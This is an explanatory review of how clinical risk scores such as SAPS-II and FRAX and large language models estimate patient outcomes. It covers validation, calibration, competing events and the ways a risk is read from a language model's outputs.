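# Large language models as predictors of patient outcomes: reliability, calibration and comparison with validated risk scores

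## Prognosis, patient records and language models

A prognostic model is a rule or program that estimates a patient's chance of a future outcome within a stated time. Doctors have long made these estimates with printed point scores and web calculators, and researchers are now trying large language models, the programs behind chatbots. For example, a 72-year-old woman at the end of her first day in an intensive care unit may be awake and answering questions but have passed less than half a litre of urine since she arrived. A prognostic model could use these facts to estimate her chance of dying in the unit.

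Each finding taken alone gives a rough estimate of this woman's risk of death, and the estimates disagree. In *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict deaths in intensive care. Among the 9,928 patients they describe, 27% of those aged 70 to 74 died in the unit, as did 20% of those as alert as this woman and 53% of those who passed as little urine. A prognostic model has to combine such findings into a single estimate for each patient.

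A prognostic model predicts a patient's future outcomes, whereas a diagnostic model estimates whether a condition is present now. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting both kinds of model, makes the same distinction.

### What a prediction has to specify

*Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues, 2013) describes a prognostic model as a way to convert a patient's state at a starting point into the risk of a specific endpoint within a specific period. A risk of "30%" means little unless the starting point, endpoint and period are all specified.

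The outcome is the event to be predicted, and the horizon is the period in which it has to happen. Changing the horizon can greatly change how common the outcome is. Among 73,181 intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital, 11.6% ended with a death in hospital, and in 38.6% the patient was dead within a year. The horizon for "death in hospital" is the length of the stay, which differs from patient to patient.

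The prediction time is when the model must produce its prediction, and its inputs may include only what is known by then. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the example of a model used before surgery to predict death in the 28 days after it, which cannot use anything recorded during the operation. For the woman in intensive care, a prediction made on day one cannot use a blood culture that turns positive on day three.

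A cohort is the group of patients whose records supply the findings and the outcomes. Its entry rules can affect both how common the outcome is and which patients a model describes. In Wei and colleagues' intensive-care cohort, 22% of patients died in the unit, about twice the 11.6% of all intensive-care stays at the same Boston hospital that ended with a death in hospital. The study had reused an earlier paper's selection of patients. Its second cohort, for predicting fractures, consists of 11,522 people aged 50 or over who had a bone-density scan and at least two years of follow-up. Nobody can know on the day of the scan who will still be attending two years later, so a model built on this cohort describes the patients who kept attending.

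A patient is censored when follow-up ends before the outcome is seen. If a woman has a scan in 2020 and has had no fracture by her last clinic visit in 2024, her time to fracture is known only to be at least four years. In the fracture cohort, 859 people had a fracture during follow-up and the other 93% were censored. Dropping the censored patients would leave only people who had a fracture. Keeping them is especially awkward for language models, because the usual training method needs a correct answer for every example, and a censored patient's exact time to fracture is unknown.

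A competing event prevents the outcome or changes its chance. Death is a competing event when the outcome is a fracture, and discharge is one when the outcome is death in intensive care. Suppose ten patients enter a unit. Four recover and leave on day three, two of the remaining six die on day five, and the last four go home later. Two of the ten died, so the risk was 20%. An analyst who treats the four early discharges as censored will instead calculate the risk among the remaining six, which is two in six, or 33%. This is wrong because it assumes that the patients who were well enough to leave would have died at the same rate as those who were not.

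In *Evaluating mortality in intensive care units*, Resche-Rigon, Azoulay and Chevret (2005) argued that discharged patients cannot represent those who remain, because doctors discharge patients whose condition has changed. Among 203 cancer patients with acute respiratory failure, a method that accounts for this gave a 47.8% risk of hospital death by day 60, equal to the observed proportion (97 of 203).

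The error can be large, and a careless test will not reveal it. In *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021) tested a widely recommended equation for predicting kidney failure on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. Over five years, more of these patients died without kidney failure than developed it. In the tenth of patients with an average predicted risk of 81%, only 58% had kidney failure. When Ramspek and colleagues treated the deaths as ordinary censoring, the equation looked excellent because the test relied on the same false assumption as the equation. The fracture study by Wei and colleagues could have the same problem because it followed patients until a fracture or their last recorded visit, which does not distinguish patients who died from those who moved away.

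### The health record

An electronic health record is a hospital's running file on a patient. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, list what one hospital's system contains: measurements, such as laboratory results and bedside vital signs; medication orders and doses; diagnosis and procedure codes, which exist largely for billing; and free text, including radiology reports and discharge summaries.

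These entries are made at different times. Trained coders assign the diagnosis codes, up to 39 for one hospital stay, after reading the signed notes, and a doctor writes the discharge summary when the stay is over. The database can hold both alongside a blood pressure reading from the first hour, so a researcher who wants a first-day prediction has to exclude the codes and the summary.

Someone has to write a patient record out as text before a language model can use it. Wei and colleagues turned each cell of a table into a short statement such as "Age is 79" and joined the statements with semicolons. This simple method works for a few dozen chosen variables, but whole records are far bigger. In *Large Language Models are Powerful EHR Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) worked with 6,739 patients who had on average about 6,200 recorded events each, and they had room for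 roughly 16,000 characters per patient. They kept the last three values of 24 common measurements, marked many of them low, normal or high, and then listed visits with the most recent first. A good deal of selection therefore happens before the language model receives any text, and it can go wrong. Hegselmann and colleagues have warned that their text included the length of the current stay, which revealed part of the answer the model was meant to predict.

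### Language models

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text. During training, the program predicts the next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the program's weights, which are billions of internal numbers. To produce a sentence, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It usually picks partly by chance, so the same input can give different outputs. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a 2026 article on radiology research, describes this as a difference from older medical AI.

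Next-token training does not require following patients over time. A language model may well have learned from textbooks that low urine output is a bad sign in intensive care, but there is no particular reason to expect this training to teach it accurately how often such patients die in a given unit and year.

There are two main ways to get a prediction from a language model. In zero-shot use, someone describes the patient and asks the model for the risk, without training it on the task or giving it worked examples. Fine-tuning trains the model further on patient records whose outcomes are known, which changes its weights. Here, "base model" means the model as it was before this fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues used two base models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. Both are small enough for a hospital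 to run on its own machines. The fine-tuning was short, with one pass through the training examples for deaths in intensive care and two for fractures.

A zero-shot risk estimate draws on what the model learned from general text. Fine-tuning also trains the model on thousands of local patients and their outcomes, the same data that a conventional statistical model built on that cohort would use. If a fine-tuned model predicts well, the local data may be part of the reason.

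### Development and testing

Development means building the model, including any fine-tuning. A model's score on the patients used to build it nearly always overstates its performance. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* with data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. They built models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten variables of random noise. The model built on all the patients had an AUROC (a measure of ranking where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested each on the same patients used to build it, the AUROCs ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

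An internal test corrects for this with patients from the same source. The most common version in machine learning is the random split, in which researchers set aside, say, a fifth of the patients, build the model on the rest and test it on that fifth. Wei and colleagues split both of their cohorts this way. A random split catches a model that has merely memorised its training patients, which is a real danger with billions of weights, but it catches little else. The two parts share the same doctors, laboratory, coding habits and admission policy, and according to Steyerberg and colleagues they differ only by chance. Collins and colleagues object even to calling the set-aside patients "independent". If nurses at the hospital order a certain test only when they are already worried, a model can use the test order as a predictor and score well in both parts, then fail in a hospital where everyone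 gets the test.

They prefer that developers use all the data and estimate the optimism in the model's measured performance by rebuilding it hundreds of times on resampled patients. This is hardly practical for a fine-tuned language model, and they accept splitting the data when the computation is too heavy, provided both parts are very large. A fifth of the fracture cohort is about 2,300 people, with perhaps 170 fractures. That is enough to identify a bad model, but rather few for determining which of two good models is better.

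Harder tests deliberately change when or where the patients were treated. A temporal test uses later patients from the same hospital, while a geographical test uses patients from other hospitals. If a cohort spans many sites, developers can build the model on all but one site, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each site. A British model for deterioration in covid-19 was tested this way with 74,944 patients in nine regions, and its AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 throughout, which is very reassuring for a test of this kind.

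External validation tests a finished model, unchanged, on patients from an institution or population that played no part in building it. According to Riley and colleagues, it shows whether the result can be reproduced if the new patients resemble the old ones, and whether the model can be transported if they differ. Training a new model at a second hospital tests neither. Wei and colleagues used one method to predict deaths in Boston and fractures in New York, but trained and tested each model within the same cohort. The method has therefore worked in two places, but neither fitted model was tested outside its own cohort.

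The term "validation" can mislead readers who move between fields. In machine-learning papers, "validation data" often means data from the patients used to adjust a model's settings during development, which do not provide a test of the model. A single successful test does not show that a model will work elsewhere or later, because performance varies with place and period. The TRIPOD+AI guideline states that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model.

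### The MIMIC databases

Much of this research uses records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its database, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), began as monitor recordings from some 90 patients. MIMIC-III, published in 2015, covered more than 40,000 patients. The current version, MIMIC-IV, covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). Any researcher who completes a course on human research and signs a data agreement can use it. This openness has made it popular and lets rival teams work from the same patients' records.

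MIMIC-IV's privacy protections limit what studies can do with it. The database omits deaths more than a year after a patient's last discharge, so patients still alive at that point are censored, and researchers cannot use it to predict five-year survival. It also shifts each patient's dates by a different random amount. Researchers can place an admission only within a three-year band, such as 2017 to 2019, so they can run only coarse temporal tests.

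All MIMIC-IV patients were treated at one Boston hospital, so splitting the dataset cannot show how a model performs at another hospital. In 2022 the maintainers removed the records of 15,748 patients to keep as a hidden test set, but those patients were also treated in Boston. Other public databases could provide a test at other hospitals, including eICU, which covers about 200,000 stays at 208 American hospitals.

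### What to ask of a predictor

Suppose a language model estimates that a woman in intensive care has a 40% risk of dying in the unit. A reliable model should rank patients well, giving higher risks to those who go on to die than to those who recover. It should also be well calibrated, so that about 40 of every 100 patients given a 40% risk do die. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, since halving every risk leaves the order of patients unchanged. A language model's estimates also need to be stable, so that she would get 40% again if someone ran the program a second time or listed her findings in a different order. Each of these properties also needs to be checked in other hospitals and other years.

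The last question is whether the prediction helps doctors make better decisions and whether patients fare better as a result. Researchers rarely study this. Steyerberg and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on prognostic models published in leading medical journals between 2006 and 2009. Sixty-one described the development of a model, 21 described an external validation, and two examined a model's effect on care.

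## How SAPS-II and FRAX turn findings into a risk

A clinical score is a published prognostic model with fixed inputs and weights, so two doctors who enter the same findings get the same risk. Wei and colleagues compared their language models with two such scores. The Simplified Acute Physiology Score II (SAPS-II) estimates the chance that an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. FRAX estimates the chance that someone will break a bone within ten years.

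### SAPS-II

Jean Roger Le Gall and colleagues built SAPS-II from 13,152 consecutive admissions to 137 intensive care units in 12 countries (*A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)*, 1993). The admissions all date from the last three months of 1991, according to ClinCalc's online *SAPS II Calculator*. The developers excluded burn, coronary care and heart surgery patients and anyone under 18, so the score does not apply to them.

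SAPS-II has 17 variables. Twelve are physiological, including heart rate, systolic blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness. The others are age, type of admission (planned surgery, emergency surgery or medical) and three diseases: AIDS, metastatic cancer and blood cancer. Doctors can calculate the score without choosing a main diagnosis, which is useful on a patient's first day in intensive care.

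SAPS-II scores each physiological variable at its worst value in the first 24 hours, meaning the value that gets the most points. The points rise in steps: in the table in *Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II) and expanded version*, a systolic pressure of 100 to 199 gets 0 points, 70 to 99 gets 5, and anything below 70 gets 13. A heart rate of 125 gets 4 points and a heart rate of 35 gets 11, so a patient who had both within those 24 hours gets 11. Deep coma gets 26, more than any other finding, and the highest possible total is 163.

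The 72-year-old woman from the previous section gets 15 points for her age, 11 for passing less than half a litre of urine and 6 for being a medical patient. If her systolic pressure dipped to 95 at some point, she gets 5 more, for a total of 37 if everything else stayed normal. If she had also been deeply drowsy, at 6 to 8 on the 15-point Glasgow coma scale, another 13 points would bring her total to 50.

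A formula then converts the total into a probability *p* of dying in hospital:

logit(*p*) = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × score + 0.9971 × ln(score + 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds, so *p* = e^logit / (1 + e^logit). *Mortality prediction using SAPS II* (Le Gall, Neumann and colleagues, 2005) gives the same formula and numbers. For a score of 37, the three terms are −7.763, 2.727 and 3.627, which add up to −1.409, or a risk of 19.6%. For a score of 50, they are −7.763, 3.685 and 3.920, which add up to −0.158, or a risk of 46.1%, so the extra 13 points more than double the woman's risk.

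These two scores are close to averages in Wei and colleagues' intensive-care cohort, where the mean was 37.25 for all patients and 50.29 for those who died. The similarity between the 20% risk at a score of 37 and the 22% of the cohort who died does not show that the formula works well there, because the risk at the average score is not the average risk. The outcomes also differ, because SAPS-II predicts death anywhere in the hospital, while the 22% includes only deaths in the intensive-care unit.

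The developers offered SAPS-II as a starting point for judging how well intensive care units perform. A unit adds up its patients' predicted risks to get an expected number of deaths and compares this with the actual number. Haaland, Lindemark and colleagues (2014), in *A calibration study of SAPS II with Norwegian intensive care registry data*, list other uses, such as describing how ill patients are and balancing the groups in clinical trials. They also warn that such scores are not suitable for predicting an individual's chance of survival.

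### FRAX

A World Health Organization collaborating centre in Sheffield released FRAX in 2008. *Update of the fracture risk prediction tool FRAX* (Vandenput, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) lists its inputs as age, sex, body mass index and seven yes-or-no questions about previous fragility fracture, a parent's hip fracture, smoking, heavy drinking, steroid tablets, rheumatoid arthritis and other diseases that weaken bone. Bone density at the hip is optional. The original tool counts a blank answer to a yes-or-no question as "no", so a record that omits a risk factor produces a lower risk estimate.

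FRAX returns two ten-year probabilities, one for hip fracture and one for "major osteoporotic fracture", which covers the hip, spine, forearm and upper arm. In the first British version, a 65-year-old woman with a body mass index of 25 and no risk factors had an 8.6% chance of a major fracture and a 1.3% chance of a hip fracture. A previous fragility fracture raised these to 16.4% and 3.2%.

Behind each probability are two hazards. A hazard is the rate at which an event happens among people to whom it has not yet happened. Suppose *h*(*t*) is the hazard of fracture and *d*(*t*) the hazard of death, *t* years from now. The chance of still being alive and without a fracture at time *t* is

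*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [*h*(*u*) + *d*(*u*)] d*u*)

and the ten-year probability of fracture is

*p* = ∫₀¹⁰ *h*(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*

With a constant fracture hazard of 2% a year and no deaths, *p* would be 18.1%. If 10% a year also die, *p* falls to 11.6%, because many people die before they would have had a fracture. FRAX therefore treats death as a competing event, which SAPS-II does not need to do. The effect is visible in the British figures, where men with extremely low bone density (4 standard deviations below the young adult average) had a ten-year hip fracture risk of 16.0% at age 50 but only 8.3% at age 90.

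The developers estimated the weight of each risk factor separately in nine groups, totalling 46,340 people from several continents, and then averaged the results, counting the more precise estimates more heavily. Some risk factors, such as smoking, affect the hazards of both fracture and death. To make a version for a particular country, the developers keep the weights and scale the hazards until the average at each age matches that country's rates. *Epidemiology of hip fracture in Iraq* describes a recent version based on Iraqi hip fracture and death rates. By 2022 there were versions for 78 countries.

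The accuracy of a national version of FRAX depends on the quality of the country's data. Britain had few figures on spinal fractures, for instance, so the developers assumed the ratio of spinal to hip fractures was the same as in Sweden.

Doctors use FRAX to decide whom to treat, and more than 120 guidelines recommend it (Sidhu, Donaldson and Boyd, 2026, *Advancing fracture risk prediction*). *The 2024 UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* sets a probability above which doctors should offer drugs. Up to age 70, this threshold is the risk of a woman of the same age who has already had a fracture. Because treatment depends on the absolute probability, far more people would get drugs if FRAX doubled everyone's estimated risk.

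### What "validated" means

Papers often describe SAPS-II and FRAX as validated. This should mean that researchers have tested the finished score on patients other than those used to develop it, for a stated outcome, and know where it fails.

The 1993 SAPS-II study does not meet this standard by itself, and the stronger evidence comes from later patients. Its developers built the score on a random 65% of their patients and tested it on the other 35%, which is an internal test. The AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, was 0.88 in the first group and 0.86 in the second.

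A score's performance can also depend on the outcome it is used to predict. *Early Prediction of Seven-Day Mortality in Intensive Care Unit* reports an AUROC of only 0.678 for SAPS-II in predicting death within seven days. But in *Predictive Performance of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) II*, Granholm, Møller and colleagues (2016) found nearly the same AUROC for death within 90 days (0.79) as for death in hospital (0.80).

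### SAPS-II in later patients

Le Gall and colleagues tested the original formula on 77,490 admissions to 106 French units in 1998 and 1999. It ranked patients about as well as in 1993, but there were 84 deaths for every 100 it predicted. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes this as underestimation.) Among patients admitted for a drug overdose, there were 21 deaths for every 100 predicted. These patients made up between 0% and 40% of a unit's admissions, so a unit could look excellent simply because it admitted many of them.

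Haaland and colleagues did the same with 30,712 Norwegian patients from 2008 to 2010 and found 73 deaths for every 100 predicted. Granholm and colleagues studied 1,034 emergency admissions in 11 countries in the winter of 2013–14. All three teams also refitted the formula, keeping each patient's score and changing only how it is converted to a risk. The table gives the risk of hospital death for the same score under each formula. The French and Norwegian risks are calculated from the published equations.

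| Patients | AUROC | Deaths per 100 predicted by the 1993 formula | Risk at score 30 | Risk at score 50 | Risk at score 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 countries, 1991 | 0.86 | – | 10.6% | 46.1% | 83.8% |
| France, 1998–99 (Le Gall and colleagues) | 0.86 | 84 | 9.8% | 34.9% | 67.9% |
| Norway, 2008–10 (Haaland and colleagues) | 0.83 | 73 | 8.5% | 28.9% | 57.5% |
| 11 countries, 2013–14 (Granholm and colleagues) | 0.80 | – | 7.9% | 26.6% | 60.3% |

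In 1991, a patient with a SAPS-II score of 50 had a nearly even chance of dying; two decades later, the chance was about one in four. Granholm and colleagues attribute this mainly to better intensive care, since hospital deaths have fallen even after allowing for changes in who is admitted. Haaland and colleagues note that a poor unit in 2010 may do much better than an excellent one did in 1990, and they would like hospitals to refit the formula every two or three years.

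The Norwegian results show most clearly that a score can rank patients acceptably in a new population and still give the wrong absolute risks. About 19% of the patients died in hospital, whereas the 1993 formula implied roughly 27%. After refitting, there were 99 deaths for every 100 predicted, but the AUROC stayed at 0.83 because refitting did not change how patients were ranked. An AUROC therefore does not show whether a score's risks are out of date.

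Refitting the conversion also leaves errors in particular groups of patients. In France, it brought the predicted total of deaths into line with the actual total, but only a quarter as many overdose patients died as predicted. Le Gall and colleagues had to add six variables, including overdose, to correct this. The added variables also raised the AUROC to 0.879.

SAPS-II probably also ranks patients slightly less well than it did in 1993. Granholm and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.80, clearly below the original 0.86. Some of the drop may be because they left out planned admissions, who seldom die and are easy to rank. They also had to estimate the score for the 17% of patients with missing measurements.

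SAPS 3, the successor to SAPS-II, has existed since 2005 and is based on 16,784 patients from 303 units. Granholm and colleagues report that later comparisons have not shown it to be markedly better, and suggest that this may be why SAPS-II is still widely used.

### FRAX in other populations

How well FRAX ranks people depends heavily on who they are. Sidhu and colleagues collected results from many cohorts, and these four all concern hip fracture predicted without a bone density measurement:

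| People | Number | Age | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of an Israeli health service | 1,054,815 | 50–90 | 0.815 |
| Residents of Manitoba, Canada | 71,209 | 40 and over | 0.766 |
| American women | 64,739 | 50–64 | 0.65 |
| Swedish women | 3,028 | 75–80 | 0.591 |

Much of this spread is probably due to age. In the first British version, a woman with no other risk factors had a ten-year hip fracture risk of 0.2% at 50 and 7% at 80, so almost any model that includes age will do well in a cohort aged 50 to 90. In a cohort of women aged 75 to 80, a model has to rely mostly on the other risk factors. For this reason, Sidhu and colleagues advise against using these figures to rank tools across studies.

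Major fractures are harder to predict than hip fractures. The AUROC for them was 0.714 in Israel, 0.639 in Manitoba and 0.570 in Sweden. Adding bone density raised the Manitoba figure only modestly, to 0.664.

Experts disagree about how thoroughly independent researchers have tested FRAX. *Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance*, a British study of the rival tool QFracture, states that only QFracture and a third tool, Garvan, have been externally validated repeatedly. Given the cohorts above, that seems to understate how much FRAX's ranking of patients by risk has been tested. There is less evidence on its calibration, which Sidhu and colleagues leave out of their review.

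Chijiwa (2025), in *Discrepancy Between the 10-Year Probability of Major Osteoporotic Fracture with FRAX*, followed 931 patients at a single Japanese centre for ten years and found that FRAX's risks were too high for the low-risk groups and too low for the high-risk group. Chijiwa attributes this to a tendency to fall, cognitive impairment and lifestyle-related diseases, none of which FRAX has an input for. The study is small, and it is hard to know how far a result from one centre applies elsewhere, but it fits other evidence on what FRAX leaves out. *Falls Predict Fractures Independently of FRAX Probability*, for example, bases the finding in its title on combined cohorts of men from Hong Kong, Sweden and the United States.

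Vandenput and colleagues, who include FRAX's developers, acknowledge that the yes-or-no questions lose information. Someone on a low dose of steroids gets the same risk estimate as someone on a high dose, one earlier fracture counts as much as four, and a fracture last month counts as much as one ten years ago. FRAX has no separate question about diabetes, and *Diagnosis and management of diabetes and co-existing osteoporosis (Update 2026)*, an Austrian guideline, warns that it underestimates fracture risk in people with the disease.

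An add-on called FRAXplus multiplies the original probability to correct for some of these omissions, including steroid dose, recent fractures and falls. In *Impact of FRAXplus adjustments vs FRAX on fracture risk classification*, researchers with a Swiss registry kept only the correction that gave each patient the highest risk, so a patient with both a recent fall and a high steroid dose got only one. FRAXplus ranks patients by risk only slightly better than FRAX. Among the Swedish women, it raised the AUROC for hip fracture from 0.591 to 0.601 without bone density, and from 0.659 to 0.664 with it.

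### The planned update of FRAX

A full revision of FRAX is under way. In 2022, Vandenput and colleagues published a plan to re-estimate every weight and test new risk factors, such as falls and diabetes, on 64 cohorts with 2,138,428 people and 116,117 major fractures. Results have since come out one risk factor at a time, with body mass index in 2025 (Harvey, Johansson and colleagues, *Body mass index and subsequent fracture risk*) and bone density in March 2026 (*Predictive value of BMD for hip and other fractures*). Sidhu and colleagues' October 2026 review of the established tools covered FRAX and FRAXplus but no revised version, so a FRAX probability calculated in 2026 still comes from the original weights.

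## How a language model produces a risk estimate

To get a risk estimate from a language model, researchers have to write the patient's record as text and then convert the model's output into a number. They can do this conversion in at least six ways, and "25%" can mean quite different things depending on the method.

### From table row to text

Serialisation means turning a table row into text, usually by writing a short statement for each column, as Wei and colleagues did. For the 72-year-old woman in intensive care, this could give "Age is 72; admission type is medical; lowest systolic pressure is 95; urine output is 450 mL".

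*TabLLM* (2022), an early study of language models on tables, tested nine formats for converting table rows to text and warned that performance is very sensitive to the exact wording. *Towards Better Serialization of Tabular Data for Few-shot Classification* (2023) reported that the plain template "The [column name] is [value]" worked best. A template can also add information that is not in the table. The one used in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) described all 660 hospital patients as "getting worse" before listing their blood pressures and laboratory results.

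Clinical notes are already text, but they are often too long to use in full. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, used hospital discharge summaries to predict which cancer patients would die within 90 days. They cut each long summary to its first 2,000 and last 1,000 tokens, which shortened between 37% and 66% of the summaries, depending on the type of cancer.

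### The probability of an answer token

Suppose a researcher adds a question to the woman's record: "Will this patient die in the unit? Answer yes or no." The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If *z* stands for a logit and only the two allowed answers count, the formula is

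*p*(yes) = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no))

If the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 3.1 for "no", their exponentials are 7.39 and 22.20, so *p* is 7.39 / (7.39 + 22.20), or 25%. Over the whole vocabulary, "yes" might have a probability of 18% and "no" 54%, with the rest going to other tokens, such as "The". The result is the same, because 18 / (18 + 54) is also 25%.

Several tokens can represent the same answer. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, had four models label 768 women as at HIGH or LOW risk of developing diabetes, and added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each word. Zhan and colleagues read the probabilities one or more tokens after the first, because their main model, Qwen3-8B, always produced a quotation mark or a formatting symbol before its answer.

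In zero-shot use, the 25% is only the probability that "yes" comes next, and it has not been fitted to data from patients with known outcomes. In the zero-shot test by Zhan and colleagues, the model rated the answer meaning death as more probable for 36% of patients, averaged over 11 cancers, but only 16% died. The same scores ranked patients well, with an average AUROC of 0.858.

### A written-out percentage

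A simpler method is to ask the model for the risk directly. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) did this for 500 coronary-care patients, with a prompt that asked for the risk of death in hospital as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. The model generates this number one token at a time, as it does any other text. Without further training, this method uses no outcome data, and the number is a probability only in the sense that the prompt asked for one.

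Written-out risks also tend to be coarse, and two patients who are both given "20%" cannot be ranked against each other. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) predicted death in hospital for 3,228 intensive-care patients. The written-out risks from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, took only 55 distinct values, and seven of these covered 75% of the patients. The answer-token probabilities took 1,375 distinct values.

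Training a model to write better percentages is difficult because patient records show whether each patient died or survived, but not the patient's true risk. If the training examples used 0% and 100% as the correct answers, the model would learn to write only extreme values. Jang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by rewarding the model according to how well its stated risks match outcomes.

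### The share of "yes" answers

A model that picks its tokens partly at random can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and the proportion of "yes" answers can be used as the risk estimate. If it answers "yes" in three runs out of ten, the estimated risk is 30%. When the model answers immediately, without reasoning first, this is mostly a slower way to measure the probability it assigns to the "yes" token. With only ten runs, a model that has a 25% chance of answering "yes" could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 10% to 40%.

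Repeated sampling is more useful when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning often states a verdict that the answer token then repeats. Jang and colleagues found that 72% of gpt-oss-120b's written rationales ended with a verdict, and that the model's most probable answer always had a probability of at least 0.9998. Separate runs can reach different verdicts, so counting them gives a somewhat more graded estimate. The count needed about 30 runs per patient to rank patients better than a single written-out percentage.

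The count estimates how often the model reaches a given verdict. Like a zero-shot token probability, it is calculated without outcome data, so it need not match how often patients die.

### Training on outcomes

Fine-tuning provides that link. For each training patient, the procedure reads the probability *p* of the answer "yes" and calculates the cross-entropy loss, where *y* is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not:

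loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

If the model estimates the woman's risk of death at 25%, the loss is 1.39 if she dies and 0.29 if she survives. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over thousands of patients. Developers use the same loss for next-token training, but here it applies only to the answer token.

This loss is a reason to treat the number as a probability, because the average loss is lowest when the number matches the observed frequency. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 20 of them die. The average loss is 0.69 if the model gives them all a risk of 50%, 0.64 at 5%, and 0.50 at 20%, which is the lowest value possible.

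The model's average risk estimate matches the frequency of the outcome in its training set, which developers often change. When deaths are rare, for example, they may include each one several times, as Jang and colleagues did with patients who had the rarer outcome. If the original data contain 20 deaths and 80 survivors, and each death is included four times, the training set has 80 of each and the model learns an average risk of 50% instead of 20%.

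Risk estimates from fine-tuned models can need correction. In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights to predict type 2 diabetes within a year and read the risk from its answer tokens. The average predicted risk was 21.3%, but only 6.0% of patients developed diabetes. They then fitted a recalibration formula that multiplies the log-odds by 1.0049 and subtracts 1.5693, which lowered the average to 6.0%. For example, the formula turns a risk of 25% into 6.5%.

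Training on outcome data improves a model's ranking of patients more for some tasks than for others. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens of hospital notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text. Before fine-tuning, the version with a billion weights had an AUROC of 0.56 for death in hospital and 0.48 for readmission within 30 days. Fine-tuning on each outcome raised these to 0.96 and 0.77. More next-token training had improved the models' reading comprehension but left their predictions near chance. For death, however, the best zero-shot general model reached 0.94, so the gain from fine-tuning over that model was much smaller than Lang1's own improvement.

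### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory when there are billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large square or rectangular tables called matrices. For a matrix *W*, LoRA uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With *B* only 8 columns wide and *A* only 8 rows high, the two together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The loss is the same as in full fine-tuning, so LoRA does not change what the risk means. It does limit how far training can move the model.

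Shueh and colleagues used LoRA. Jiang and colleagues also used it, to fine-tune a general model with 70 billion weights. That model did worse on all five of their tasks than the fine-tuned Lang1 model, which has one billion weights. This is weak evidence against LoRA, because Lang1 had also been trained on the hospital's own notes.

### An embedding and a small regression

As text passes through a language model, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers. Researchers can take one of these lists, or a summary of several, as a description of the whole record. This is called an embedding, and for the smaller of the two models that Gao and colleagues used, it had 4,096 numbers. A logistic regression then turns the embedding *h* into a risk:

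*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*·*h* + *b*))

Here *a* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Researchers fit *a* and *b* by minimising cross-entropy on patients with known outcomes, and leave the language model unchanged.

This is similar to reading an answer token. Zhan and colleagues point out that the zero-shot log-odds are roughly *u*·*h*, where *u* is a list of weights fixed by the model's original training. The regression replaces *u* with weights fitted to recorded deaths. Fitting them on 8,126 training records raised the average AUROC only from 0.858 to 0.868, so the zero-shot answer already used most of the ranking information that such a regression could extract.

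The regression's output can be a proper probability, subject to the same warning about the training set. Zhan and colleagues weighted deaths more heavily so that deaths and survivals had equal total weight. Although 16% of patients died, a patient at average risk would then get a prediction of about 50%. This does not affect a study of how well the model ranks patients, but the predictions should not be read as risks.

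### A classification layer

Developers can also replace the part of the model that scores the whole vocabulary with a new layer that has a single output, the risk. They train this layer on known outcomes with the cross-entropy loss and adjust the language model's weights at the same time, either fully or through LoRA. The embedding therefore changes during training to suit the outcome, unlike the fixed embedding used in a separate regression.

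Treating the result as a probability is as justified as it is for a fine-tuned answer token. Training fits many more weights than a small regression does, so the model can more easily memorise the training patients. The altered model cannot generate text, so it can no longer explain its prediction in words.

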